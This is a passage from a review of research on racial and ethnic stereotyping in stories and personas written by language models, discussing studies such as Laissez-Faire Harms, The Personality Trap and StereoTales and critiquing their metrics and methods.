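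Of the three models Raj and colleagues tested, Aya-Expanse 8B mostly explained both success and failure by difficulty and luck, whereas a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama 3.3 70B relied most on effort. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their results for race are mixed. White and Black men both received mainly external explanations, a result the researchers call counterintuitive. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men of the same groups.

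In a second experiment, two people succeeded or failed together. All three models attributed failure to the person more than when that person appeared alone. Qwen gave less personal credit for success, especially to East Asian people, while Aya and Llama gave more. The paper's summary, that models reduce the credit for success when two people appear together, therefore describes only Qwen.

The measure has two gaps that matter for race. It counts effort and ability as the same kind of cause, so it can't distinguish a model that portrays Asian students as gifted from one that portrays them as merely diligent. It also doesn't include discrimination as a possible answer, so a model that attributed a Black applicant's failure to a racist interviewer would have to choose difficulty or bad luck.

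The same story can look good on one measure and bad on another. If a Black character loses a promotion because of racism, the failure has an external cause, which Raj and colleagues treat as the favourable kind of explanation. In a list of associations, the same story adds to the count for "experiences racial scrutiny". "Struggles to communicate" can't be defended as an external cause, because it places the problem in the character.

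### Whether a story about racism stereotypes its victim

Suppose a model writes about a Black woman whom a guard follows around a museum. One view is that this story fits the negative prompt exactly, because racism is a real negative experience and a model that gave Black and White characters identical misfortunes would portray a world without it.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) make the most developed argument for this side in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, although they don't discuss hardship in stories. They object to colour-blindness, the ideal of treating everyone alike regardless of race, arguing that ignoring past and present discrimination makes it easier to attribute inequality to innate differences. Yet 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed rewarded a model for treating all groups the same. A colour-blind model can also produce absurd results, as when Google's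 Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

Wang and colleagues use the term "difference awareness" for the ability to recognise legitimate differences between groups. Their test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. One question of the first kind asks who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota tribal member or a White American.

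DiffAware is the share of questions of the first kind on which the model picks the correct group. CtxtAware is the number of those correct answers divided by the total of those answers and the cases in which the model distinguished between groups when it shouldn't have. For example, a model that picks the correct group in 600 of 1,000 questions of the first kind has a DiffAware score of 0.6. If it also wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 questions of the second kind, its CtxtAware score is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always treats groups alike has a DiffAware score of zero.

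GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored nearly perfectly on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. Across ten models, the more capable ones scored better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Wang and colleagues pooled questions about race with those about gender and religion, so the results don't show how well the models handle race in particular.

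Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think that models can often recognize when groups should be treated differently but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They had models decide whether a question called for equal or different treatment before answering it. This produced the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, including tests of recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna. However, a model can also raise its DiffAware score by distinguishing between groups indiscriminately, so a second measure, CtxtAware, is needed. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that prompts encouraging difference awareness improved DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

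In these results, models answering questions about fairness tend to ignore differences that matter, while in the story studies they add differences that nobody requested, such as a language barrier for a character whom the prompt describes only as Asian. The tests used different models, but a single model could do both. Chat training may teach a model to be even-handed when the subject is obviously fairness, without changing the plots it learned from its training texts.

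Difference awareness doesn't settle the dispute about stories. Wang and colleagues exclude open-ended writing from their test because a story prompt doesn't specify whether the story should show the world as it is or as it should be. For such tasks they recommend leaving the choice to the user, as when a translation program offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender. A writing tool could similarly offer one plot about a racist landlord and another about a flooded kitchen.

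The opposing view is that stories about racism confine a group to a single plot. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) describes a recurring plot in which someone from the dominant group rescues a struggling minority character. In one example, Sara saves Jamal, a jobless single father of three. Asian, Latine and Middle Eastern characters often face barriers presented as the result of their foreign background. The paper also criticises the stories for never mentioning the larger social structures that produce racism. This weakens the argument that such stories are realistic, because a story in which one kind person solves the problem also misrepresents discrimination.

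A related complaint is that models make race too prominent. *Stereotypically Yours* cites research on what it calls algorithmic othering, in which models emphasise demographic markers in personas of minorities and produce "hypervisible yet reductive depictions". In that research, "immigrant" was one of the markers for Asian personas, as it was in Pan and colleagues' stories.

It may also matter who is telling the story. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026) studied counter-stories, which people on Reddit tell to dispute a racial stereotype. Some narrators describe their own experience, others describe something they witnessed, and others repeat what they heard or read. A Black man who describes being followed in a shop is giving testimony, but a language model has no experience of its own to report. The same story can also affect different audiences differently, and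 a model usually has no information about its reader, who could be a Black teenager looking for recognition or someone who has met few Black people and will take the story as typical.

The two views are more compatible than they appear, because the first concerns whether stories about racism should exist and the second concerns whether a group gets any others. A model could write about racism often enough to acknowledge it and still give most of its Black characters ordinary bad days. Realism also justifies some descriptors better than others. Other people can subject a character of any background to racial scrutiny, but a language barrier depends on the character's own history, and neither the name Zhang nor the word "Asian" implies that someone recently arrived from abroad.

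### What would separate the two readings

Judging whether the stories are realistic or repeat a single plot requires knowing what share of each group's misfortunes in the stories has a racial cause, and what share would be realistic. The lists of associations don't include counts, so they provide neither figure.

The closest existing comparison with people's own accounts concerns depression. In *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity*, Mori, Ignat and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write 3,120 posts as a depressed person of a given race and gender, describing the main source of stress in their life. They compared the posts with 2,607 answers to a similar question from an earlier survey of patients with depression and psychosis. Researchers identified topics in both sets with a program that finds words that tend to occur together.

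Every prompt requested unhappiness, but the reasons for it differed by race. GPT-3's African American posts were more likely than the others to be about racism and police violence, and its Hispanic posts were more often about immigration. The Asian posts emphasised perfectionism and comparison with others. Prominent themes in the White posts were general stress, relationships, uncertainty and the news. Similarly, White characters in Pan and colleagues' stories were also unhappy for reasons unrelated to race, although the model and task were different.

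Eight broad topics appeared in both sets, including family, work, health and money. Racism and police violence formed a topic only in GPT-3's posts, as did immigration status. This difference can't establish that the model exaggerated how much racial hardship weighs on people, because only 221 of the patients' answers, about 8%, came from Black patients, whereas a quarter of GPT-3's posts had a Black narrator. If a fifth of the Black patients had named racism, that would be about 44 answers, or 1.7% of the total, which the program could easily have missed. The same rate among GPT-3's Black narrators would be 5% of all its posts. Reading the 221 answers would be more informative than comparing the topics.

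A better test would be to give human writers the negative prompt, with the same places and characters, and sort every misfortune in their stories and the model's by cause. The writers should belong to the groups they write about, since people who imagine themselves as members of another race tend to use more stereotypes. Suppose that racism caused 30% of the misfortunes that Black writers gave to Black characters. A model at 35% would roughly reflect how those writers see the matter, while one at 80% would have replaced most of the other causes with racism.

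Surveys of discrimination would be a poorer standard because they usually measure how many people have ever experienced it, not how often it explains a bad experience at a museum. Half of the better test could use the stories that Pan and colleagues have already released. Someone could take the 10,440 stories from the negative prompt, hide the characters' names and races, and count how many of the Black characters' troubles have nothing to do with being Black.

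## Stories in which the model chooses the character's race

In the experiments described so far, the researchers fixed each character's race and studied what the model wrote about them. Other experiments leave race out of the prompt, so the model invents the characters as well as the plot. This is closer to how people usually ask for a story, but most of the stories never mention the characters' race, so the researcher has to infer it.

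### Half a million stories about Americans

The largest study of this kind is *Laissez-Faire Harms*, by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues. Between August and November 2023, they collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. "Laissez-faire" refers to leaving the models free to choose their characters.

The prompts cover 50 everyday scenarios: 15 school subjects, 15 occupations, and 20 situations between romantic partners, friends or siblings. Each scenario has two versions. In the neutral version, no character has more power than another, as when one student excels in a subject or two American partners go on a date. In the unequal version, one character ("dominant" in the study's terms) helps, treats or pays for another ("subordinate"). For example, a star student mentors a struggling one, or a doctor treats a patient. Each model wrote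 1,000 stories for each of the 100 prompts.

### Reading race from a first name

About 91% of the stories referred to people by first name only, so the researchers used first names as evidence of race. They trained a version of ChatGPT 3.5 to pick out the names. In a check on 4,600 stories, it found 99% of the names, and 98% of those it returned were correct.

A simple method would count every Maria as Latina. *Laissez-Faire Harms* instead divides each name among the groups, according to how real people with that name describe themselves:

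share of a race in a name = people with that name and race / all people with that name

For most groups, the shares come from Florida's voter records, which cover 27 million people who reported their own race. In the study's figures, 72.3% of Marias are Latine, so each Maria counts as 0.723 of a Latine character, and the remaining 0.277 is split among other groups. 88.0% of Johns are White. If eight stories are about a John and two are about a Maria, they count as at least 7.0 White characters and 1.4 Latine ones, with the remaining 1.5 spread over all the groups.

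The Florida records have no separate category for Middle Eastern people or for Pacific Islanders, so for these groups the researchers used the names of people on Wikipedia, sorted by country. The figures for both groups are rougher than the others because country is a poor substitute for race and Wikipedia probably contains too many anglicised names.

### Who appears when nobody needs help

The representation ratio compares the characters in the neutral stories with the population of the United States:

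representation ratio = a group's share of characters / its share of the population

A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of the characters equals its share of the population. White characters made up from 71.0% (ChatGPT 3.5, school stories) to 84.1% (PaLM 2, relationship stories) of the cast, compared with about 59% of the population. Their median ratio across the five models was 1.25 for school stories and 1.34 for work stories. For the other groups, the median ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in work stories.

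These ratios probably make the casts look more varied than they were. If a model named half its characters John and half Sarah, a name that is 74.9% White, the study's method would count the cast as 81% White and 19% everyone else, although a reader would probably imagine every character as White. Everyone else makes up about 41% of the population, so their combined ratio would be 0.46, in the middle of the study's reported range. A ratio of about a half can therefore mean either that a model writes minority characters at half their share of the population or that it writes almost none.

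The names suggest that almost none of the characters were from racial minorities. In 75,000 neutral stories about school, the five models named a character Sarah 11,699 times and John 5,915 times. Maria appeared 550 times, Jamal 9 times and Juan 8 times, while Priya, Hiroshi and Ahmed never appeared. No name in the stories was more than 10% likely to belong to a Native American.

### Who needs the help

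The cast changes when the prompt includes someone who needs help. To measure this change, the study divides a group's share of the subordinate roles by its share of the dominant ones:

subordination ratio = share of subordinate characters / share of dominant characters

If 10% of struggling students and 2% of star students were Black, the ratio for Black students would be 5. A ratio below 1 means the group appears more often in the dominant role. The table gives the study's counts for eight common names, summed across the five models.

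| Name | Likeliest group | Star student | Struggling student | Dominant at work | Subordinate at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Latine (72%) | 364 | 13,580 | 333 | 4,087 |
| Juan | Latine (87%) | 12 | 2,213 | 0 | 186 |
| Jamal | Black (73%) | 40 | 211 | 1 | 154 |
| Amari | Black (86%) | 1,251 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Priya | Asian (68%) | 52 | 21 | 0 | 490 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern (71%) | 0 | 134 | 0 | 46 |
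| Sarah | White (75%) | 10,925 | 5,939 | 6,822 | 5,193 |
| John | White (88%) | 5,239 | 3,005 | 9,659 | 2,872 |

Sarah and John appeared in both dominant and subordinate roles, but more often in dominant ones. Maria, Juan, Jamal and Ahmed mostly received help. The exceptions were Amari and Priya, who were more often star students than struggling ones. PaLM 2 generated all of those star students, and Amari was the largest exception because the model reused that name so often. In stories about work, Priya was subordinate in all 490 of her appearances.

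In the relationship stories, the contrast was weaker for some names. Maria was subordinate 2,439 times and dominant 1,561 times, while Juan was subordinate 965 times and dominant 115 times. John was dominant more than four times as often as subordinate.

To summarise all the names in one figure, the researchers set thresholds from 1% to 100%. They calculated the ratio at each threshold, using only the names at least that likely to belong to a group, and took the median of these ratios. They did this separately for men and women, for each setting and for each model. Asian, Black, Latine and Middle Eastern characters were subordinate in 104 of 120 comparisons, and White characters in 1 of 30.

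Some of the median ratios are very large: 1,308.6 for Latino men in Claude's school stories, 352.2 for Asian women in Claude's work stories, and 83.5 for Black men in PaLM 2's relationship stories. The latest published version of *Laissez-Faire Harms*, a two-page abstract from October 2025, gives an example of the counts behind such ratios, reporting that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once.

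### What a ratio of a thousand means

A ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If Claude had written a second star student called Juan, the ratio would have halved, from 1,380 to 690. A count of one is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the true ratio could be as low as 250 or as high as 50,000. For names that never appeared in one of the roles, the researchers added a small number to avoid dividing by zero, and the result depends partly on that number.

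Juan is clearly the struggling student more often than the star, and how often he appears in that role is more informative than the ratio between the two. About one in eleven of the struggling students in Claude's 15,000 unequal stories about school was called Juan. Across the five models, 18% of the struggling students were called Maria, compared with 0.5% of the star students. Jamal's roles at work look nearly as lopsided as Juan's at school, but he was the subordinate in only 154 of 75,000 stories, or about one in 500.

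According to the abstract, the bias "far exceeds the level of 'real-world' inequities". For the neutral stories, this claim is based on a comparison with the population. For the unequal stories, the ratio measures only the distance from equal treatment, but it is hard to think of a real gap large enough to explain the results. Even if Latine students made up 40% of struggling students and 15% of star students, their ratio would be 2.7, compared with 37 for Maria.

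The wording of the prompts is a more serious problem. The unequal prompts call only the dominant character American, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". A model might infer that the other student is not American and so choose a foreign name. The neutral prompts call both partners American or include only one person, so the two versions differ in whose nationality they state as well as in who has power.

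This could explain some of the results for Ahmed, Priya and Juan. It explains less about Jamal, whose name is familiar in the United States and doesn't suggest a foreigner. A simple check would be to ask for a story about a star student who mentors a struggling American student. If Maria were still the struggling student as often, the wording would not be the cause.

Names are also uncertain evidence of the race a model gives a character or a reader imagines. The study counts the name James as 86.8% White, so a story about a Black man called James adds almost nothing to the count of Black characters. The method detects characters with racially distinctive names, and a model may write these characters most stereotypically. Later experiments put such names in the prompt to test how the model responds.

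All five models date from 2023, and their developers have since replaced them. *Laissez-Faire Harms* is good evidence that leading models of that time reserved certain names for characters in need of help, but it can't show whether current models do. The paper's argument that such stories harm readers through stereotype threat depends on the disputed research discussed earlier.

### Newcomers and rescuers

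The counts show which characters needed help but not why, so two of the researchers read a subset of the stories, agreed on a list of stereotypes and coded the stories for them. The most common stereotype for Asian, Latine and Middle Eastern characters was the perpetual foreigner described earlier.

In one of Claude's stories, John tutors Maria in Spanish. She has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her native language, but she has trouble reading and writing it. ChatGPT 4 wrote about Ahmed, a "cantankerous" student from Cairo who struggles with English and engineering until an American called Charlie helps him. In PaLM 2's story, John helps his new Indian employee, Priya, adjust to American working culture, and she is grateful. The story contains nothing unkind, but the researchers found no portrayal of Priya that gave her any leadership qualities.

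These plots resemble the language barriers that Pan and colleagues found when they asked for bad events, although here the prompt asked only for a struggling student. The theme may also matter outside fiction. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) note in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* that generated text is now also used for simulated interviews with asylum seekers.

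The researchers call helpers such as Sara, in the story about Jamal mentioned earlier, white saviours. The prompts account for part of this plot, since every unequal prompt about a social worker or a mentor requires a rescuer. The model only chooses who is rescued, how much they contribute to the solution and whether the rescuer is White. The rescuer's race is sometimes doubtful, since the name Charlie is only 31.3% White by the study's own figures.

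The paper's main text gives examples of both plots but no counts, so it is unclear how many of the thousands of Marias were newcomers. It does give counts for some rarer characters. An Inuit person appeared in 13 stories, and was a sick patient in 12 of them. A dominant character was described as "Native American" in 19 stories, and in 18 of them the character taught a friend an old-fashioned hobby, such as making dreamcatchers. These numbers are small, but the stories come close to giving each group a single plot, even when the character is the one with something to teach.

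### Personas built from a questionnaire

Later studies avoid guessing from names by having the model state the character's race. In *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), five models turned answers to a personality questionnaire into biographies. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no items, such as whether the person is talkative or would worry about being in debt, and none of them concerns race. The models also had to fill in a form giving the person's race, occupation, religion and other details.

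Amidei and colleagues took 826 sets of answers that GPT-4o had produced for an earlier study and had each model write a biography for every set ten times. The table shows the average result.

| Model | White | Asian | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88.6% | 3.1% | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.0% | 34.8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
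| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o invented about four Black people in 8,260 biographies, and Claude and the two Llama models invented none. Nearly all the personas lived in large American cities, so the US population is a fair comparison. In this test, GPT-4o and the two Llama models produced less varied personas than the older GPT-3.5, while Claude's were more varied. All five models produced few or no Black personas, which fits the suspicion that the neutral stories in *Laissez-Faire Harms* contained fewer minority characters than the ratios imply.

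The original answers mostly describe quiet, honest people. The next experiment gives little support to the idea that they led Claude to create many Asian personas by evoking a familiar stereotype. The researchers changed the answers to produce the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that the questionnaire's designers connect with aggression and disregard for rules. The Asian share of Claude's personas fell from 35% to 12%, but the White share fell further, from 62% to 6%. Most of the personas were now in the category "other", which includes ambiguous answers.

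The personas typically worked in educated professions such as finance, technology, design and research. The paper doesn't report occupations by race, and for most of the models the comparison would be impossible because nearly all the personas were White. A model that never casts a Black character can't give Black characters stereotyped jobs, so it could look unbiased in a study that compared only jobs.

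### When the prompt asks for a diverse cast

Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, solved this problem by asking for variety. Their Persona Brainstorm Audit asks a model to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles", each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They repeated the request until they had 10,000 different profiles from each of 12 models. They used GPT-5 to sort the answers into broad categories, and people checked the result.

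The audit measures how well one characteristic predicts another, for example how much knowing a persona's ethnicity helps in guessing the occupation. It uses a statistic called Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

Here χ² is the result of the chi-squared test explained earlier, n is the number of personas, and m is the number of categories in whichever characteristic has fewer. V is 0 if ethnicity and occupation are unrelated and 1 if the association is as strong as possible.

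V adds a measure of the association's strength to a test of significance. Because V divides χ² by n, a larger sample does not by itself increase V. In the invented example at the beginning of this reference, 50 of 200 Asian characters and 10 of 200 Black characters were engineers, and χ² was 31.4. Each characteristic has two categories (Asian or Black, engineer or not), so m − 1 is 1, and V is √(31.4/400), or 0.28. In the example with 20,000 stories per group and a gap of half a percentage point, the result was also significant, but V is only 0.01.

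The same V indicates a stronger association when both characteristics have more categories, so Cao and colleagues rescaled it. They call a rescaled score above 1 "very high", which corresponds to a V above 0.29 when the characteristic with fewer categories has four. The table gives the rescaled scores for ethnicity in five successive OpenAI models, and each model's average over all 16 pairs of characteristics.

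| Model | Social class | Education | Occupation | Interest | Average of all 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 0.95 |

The scores fell until GPT-4o and then rose. GPT-5 had the strongest association between ethnicity and occupation of all 12 models. Size didn't explain the differences either, since the smallest GPT-5 model scored 0.71 on average, close to GPT-4o's score.

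Cao and colleagues suggest that training data, tuning and safety measures interact in complicated ways, but they don't test a cause. GPT-5 may be more prejudiced than GPT-4o, but it may also just be more consistent, because V rises whenever pairings become more predictable, whatever those pairings are. For example, a model might follow the request for diversity by putting a Nigerian surgeon, a Mexican teacher and a Korean chef in every list. Each list would look varied, and the surgeon would even contradict a stereotype, but V would be very high because the pairings never changed.

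Looking at the jobs would help to decide between the two, but Cao and colleagues' detailed analysis of occupations covers sexual orientation and not ethnicity. The audit therefore establishes that ethnicity predicts occupation in GPT-5's personas, but it doesn't show which jobs each ethnic group was given.

Their results for names need more caution, because V is inflated when a characteristic has many rare values. The strongest associations they report are between names and occupations, but if 10,000 personas had 1,000 different names and each persona got a job at random, V would still be about 0.32. Ethnicity has far fewer values, so its inflation is small, perhaps 0.04 with 20 kinds of occupation.

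The researchers also tried to reduce the associations by adding an instruction to represent a range of backgrounds and avoid stereotypes. Across the six models they tested, none of the 16 associations became significantly weaker. With only six models, the test could have missed a modest improvement, and the original prompt had already asked for diverse profiles. Still, such an instruction plausibly wouldn't work, because a model can list people of every background and still give each background its usual job.

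### Asking models to explain their casting

In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) tried to correct models' choices of characters' race by having the models comment on those choices first. They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, using 25 broad occupational groups from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, such as management, healthcare and food preparation.

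For each group, a model wrote 24 stories, most of them one to three sentences long, about meeting 24 professionals. In the first prompt, the researchers asked only that each story include an ethnicity and a gender. In the second, they asked for an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders. For the third, they told the model how its first set of characters had turned out, asked it to explain why, and then repeated the request for balance with the explanation included. The three prompts produced 5,400 stories.

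The study takes its list of occupations from the labour bureau, but it compares the characters with a target of equal shares rather than with real workers. The target is a quarter each for people of European, African, Hispanic or Latino, and Asian or Pacific Islander descent. The Asian or Pacific Islander group also includes Middle Eastern people. Equal shares are a defensible goal for fiction, but they differ greatly from the American population, which is about 6% Asian by the figures Dimgba and colleagues cite.

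Under the first prompt, Asian and Pacific Islander characters were the most overrepresented group in all three models, particularly in science, healthcare and management. Characters of African and Hispanic descent were consistently underrepresented. White characters usually came second, whereas they fill nearly every biography in *The Personality Trap*. The prompt's wording probably explains the difference. When a model has to give 24 people an ethnicity, it tends to choose nationalities from around the world, and more than half of the world's people live in Asia.

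The researchers measured the imbalance with total variation distance, the proportion of characters who would have to change group to reach the target shares. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and target shares. In a smaller test, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 24 architects and engineers, of whom 10 were Asian or Pacific Islander, 6 European, 4 African and 3 Hispanic, with one unclear. Five of the 24 would have to change for each group to have six, so the distance is 21%.

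Between the first prompt and the third, the distance fell only from 23.5% to 20.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, less than for the other two models. The study also divides each group's share by its target, counting men and women separately, so a ratio of 1 means the share matches the target. Claude's ratios ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 when the prompt simply asked for balance, and from 0.7 to 1.3 with the explanation. Llama's range narrowed from 0.6–1.8 to 0.85–1.3, and all eight of its groups moved closer to the target. GPT-4 Turbo's range barely changed, from 0.65–2.0 to 0.63–1.8.

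It is unclear whether the prompts worked because of the reasons given in the explanations. Claude's explanation for its many White and Asian managers was its training data, while Llama's was that it might have been correcting a historical imbalance. A model can't reliably determine either of these things, and Dimgba and colleagues treat the explanations as text, not as evidence of human-like reasoning. However, each explanation also repeated which groups had been too common or too rare. A prompt with only this information might have worked just as well, but the study didn't include one.

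The new prompt also changed the descriptors. Frequent words in Claude's stories about Asian and Pacific Islander characters had included "patient", "explained" and "discussed". With the explanation in the prompt, they included "led", "implemented" and "optimized", which suggest more authority.

Cultural clichés remained even when the numbers were balanced. The paper prints five of Llama's stories about food workers from the balanced set. An African American chef fries chicken in a soul food restaurant, a Mexican American baker makes empanadas, and the owner of an Indian food truck shares the secret of his chicken tikka masala. A Nigerian caterer is known for her jollof rice, and Emma makes a croquembouche in a French patisserie. Five stories are too few to measure how common such clichés are. By contrast, in one story from the unbalanced set, a Mexican baker called Juan explains how he makes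 his croissants.

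## Comparing current models across ten languages

Most of the stories discussed so far came from a few models writing in English. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune et al., May 2026) covers about 650,000 stories written by 23 models in ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Ukrainian. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models in early 2026.

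Six of the seven researchers work for Giskard, which sells tests of AI systems and therefore has an interest in showing that existing tests miss something. The team has released the stories, ratings and code, so others can check the results.

### One stated attribute per story

Each prompt gives one attribute of the main character, such as a region of origin, a job or an income level, and a scenario, such as playing chess, applying for food stamps or robbing a grocery store. The model makes up the other details. The 19 attributes have 79 possible values in total and there are 36 scenarios, so each model wrote 79 × 36 = 2,844 stories of about 200 words in each language. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand.

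This design combines explicit cues with open casting. The researchers can count how often the model gives the character little schooling when the prompt says the character comes from Latin America, and how often it makes the character Latin American when the prompt says only that the character is poor.

Race is not one of the 19 attributes. The closest attributes are geographic origin (11 regions), immigration status and religion. A Black American and a White American would both count as North American, so the study can't show how models write about African Americans. It also can't distinguish a White Argentine from an Indigenous Peruvian.

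The prompt calls for a story that "reveals many details" about the character's background, and suggests details such as ethnicity, origin, immigration status and housing. Few people would request a story this way. A model prompted to reveal a character's immigration status may invent one when it would otherwise not have mentioned it, so these stories probably mention migration more often than ordinary ones do. This matters less for comparisons between groups, because every group gets the same instruction and scenarios.

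Three small models then labeled every attribute in each story with a value from a fixed list, or "unknown" if the story gave no clear evidence. The final label was the majority choice, or "unknown" if there was no majority. The researchers checked the method against their own reading of 30 English and French stories. It agreed with them 86.5% of the time and contradicted them 4.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, it gave "unknown" where they had seen a clue.

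This check gave worse results for the attributes closest to race. The models contradicted the researchers about immigration status in 4 of the 30 stories. Only professional field had as many contradictions, and the paper gives no figure for geographic origin. Education had only one. The evidence is therefore better when the prompt states an origin and the model supplies the education than when the model supplies the immigration status.

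### How lift works

The researchers first tested whether one attribute depends on another, for example whether characters' education varies with their origin. They used Fisher's exact test, which works better than the chi-squared test when counts are small, and required a minimum strength of association, measured by Cramér's V. They then looked for the pairs of values responsible for each association, such as Latin America and basic education (high school or less).

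Both levels include a correction for the number of tests, which Pan and colleagues' study lacked. The corrections are meant to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%.

A significant pair also needs a lift of at least 2. Lift compares a characteristic's frequency in one group with its frequency among all the characters in the comparison:

lift = share of the group with the characteristic / share of all characters with it

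For example, one model wrote 360 stories about characters from each region (36 scenarios in ten languages), or 3,960 for all 11 regions. Suppose that 120 of the 360 Latin American characters (33.3%) had only a basic education, compared with 550 of all 3,960 characters (13.9%). The lift would be 33.3/13.9, or 2.4. The counts of 120 and 550 are invented, but Le Jeune and colleagues report a lift of 2.4 for this pair.

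Lift cannot be high when a characteristic is common. If 60% of all characters were poor, even a group in which everyone was poor would have a lift of only 1.7, too low for the study to count as an association. Rare characteristics can have a very high lift. The lift between North American origin and being Jewish was 12.5, which a model could reach by making 1% of all characters and 12.5% of North American characters Jewish.

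### Harmful associations in every model

Pooling the languages gave 784 associations, and testing each language separately gave 1,469. Many appeared in both sets, leaving 1,580 different associations. A panel in the United Kingdom rated how much each one reinforces a harmful stereotype, from 1 to 5. The researchers call an association harmful if its median rating was at least 4. By this standard, 118 of the 784 pooled associations (15%) were harmful.

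Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, along with around 200 others. MiniMax M2.5 had the fewest and Gemini 3 Flash the most. Most of the harmful ones involved a character's job, education, employment or income.

Six of the 118 associations appeared in all 23 models, including the link between low income and basic education. In the published list, 24 (20%) appeared in at least half of the models, although the paper's main text gives 25%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that models inherit these associations from similar training data. That is plausible, but the same three small models processed every story, so any stereotype those three shared would also make the 23 models look alike.

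The company's publicity overstates one result. Giskard (2026) says that all 23 models link high income with being Jewish, but the researchers' list shows this link in ten of them.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The median number of harmful associations was 34 for small models, 30 for medium ones and 33 for large ones. Models that rank higher on a public leaderboard of users' preferences had a somewhat higher number of harmful associations, with a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models. One possible reason is that more capable models are better at following the instruction to reveal details, which would leave fewer unknown attributes in their stories and make any association easier to detect.

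### Multiple-choice tests and free writing

The same models do very well on multiple-choice tests of bias. One of the best known is BBQ, from 2022. Many of its questions describe two people from different groups and ask which one did something discreditable. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ. In the stories, Anthropic's three models had between 21 and 38 harmful associations each, and Opus 4.6 had the most.

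These results are compatible. BBQ tests whether a model draws an unsupported conclusion about one person, and it lets the model decline to choose. A model writing a story about a banker has no such option if the prompt asks for details of the banker's background. Making the banker Jewish is not a mistake in any single story, so the stereotype becomes visible only when many stories are counted.

Models can also recognise stereotypes that they use. When the researchers asked the 23 models to rate the associations, every model rated some of its own as harmful. A high score on BBQ is therefore weak evidence about a model's stories, and a model that writes stereotyped bankers may still answer fairly when asked about a real one.

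### Jobs, schooling and income by origin

The table lists some of the harmful associations that involve origin, immigration status or religion, with the panel's average rating.

| The prompt states | The model supplies | Models (of 23) | Lift | Harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | basic education | 14 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Oceania | basic education | 4 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | work in agriculture | 2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
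| Work in science or technology | South Asia | 4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Work in healthcare | sub-Saharan Africa | 6 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Low income | immigrant | 6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Low income | sub-Saharan Africa | 3 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Low income | North Africa | 3 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Work in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The most widespread association in the table links Latin America with little schooling. Most of the others appeared in only a few models, while the associations between class and education appeared in every model.

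Models differed in the jobs they gave characters from sub-Saharan Africa. Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B gave them jobs in agriculture unusually often. Six other models, from Alibaba, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu, gave them jobs in science and technology unusually often, and the panel rated that association 1.6, among the least harmful of all. Like the Black entrepreneurs in Pan and colleagues' stories, it could result from a developer's attempt to counter an older stereotype.

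The panel classed the link between South Asia and jobs in science or technology as harmful, even though these jobs are prestigious.

The researchers also made a longer list for comparing languages, with no minimum lift. In this list, being an immigrant was associated with being Muslim, renting a home and working in healthcare in all ten languages when the prompt specified one of those details. The association appeared in nine languages for transgender characters, and in eight for characters who were disabled, worked in manual trades or had insecure work. Models may tend to place a character from one disadvantaged group in others too, and the instruction to reveal many details would encourage this.

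### How the language of the prompt matters

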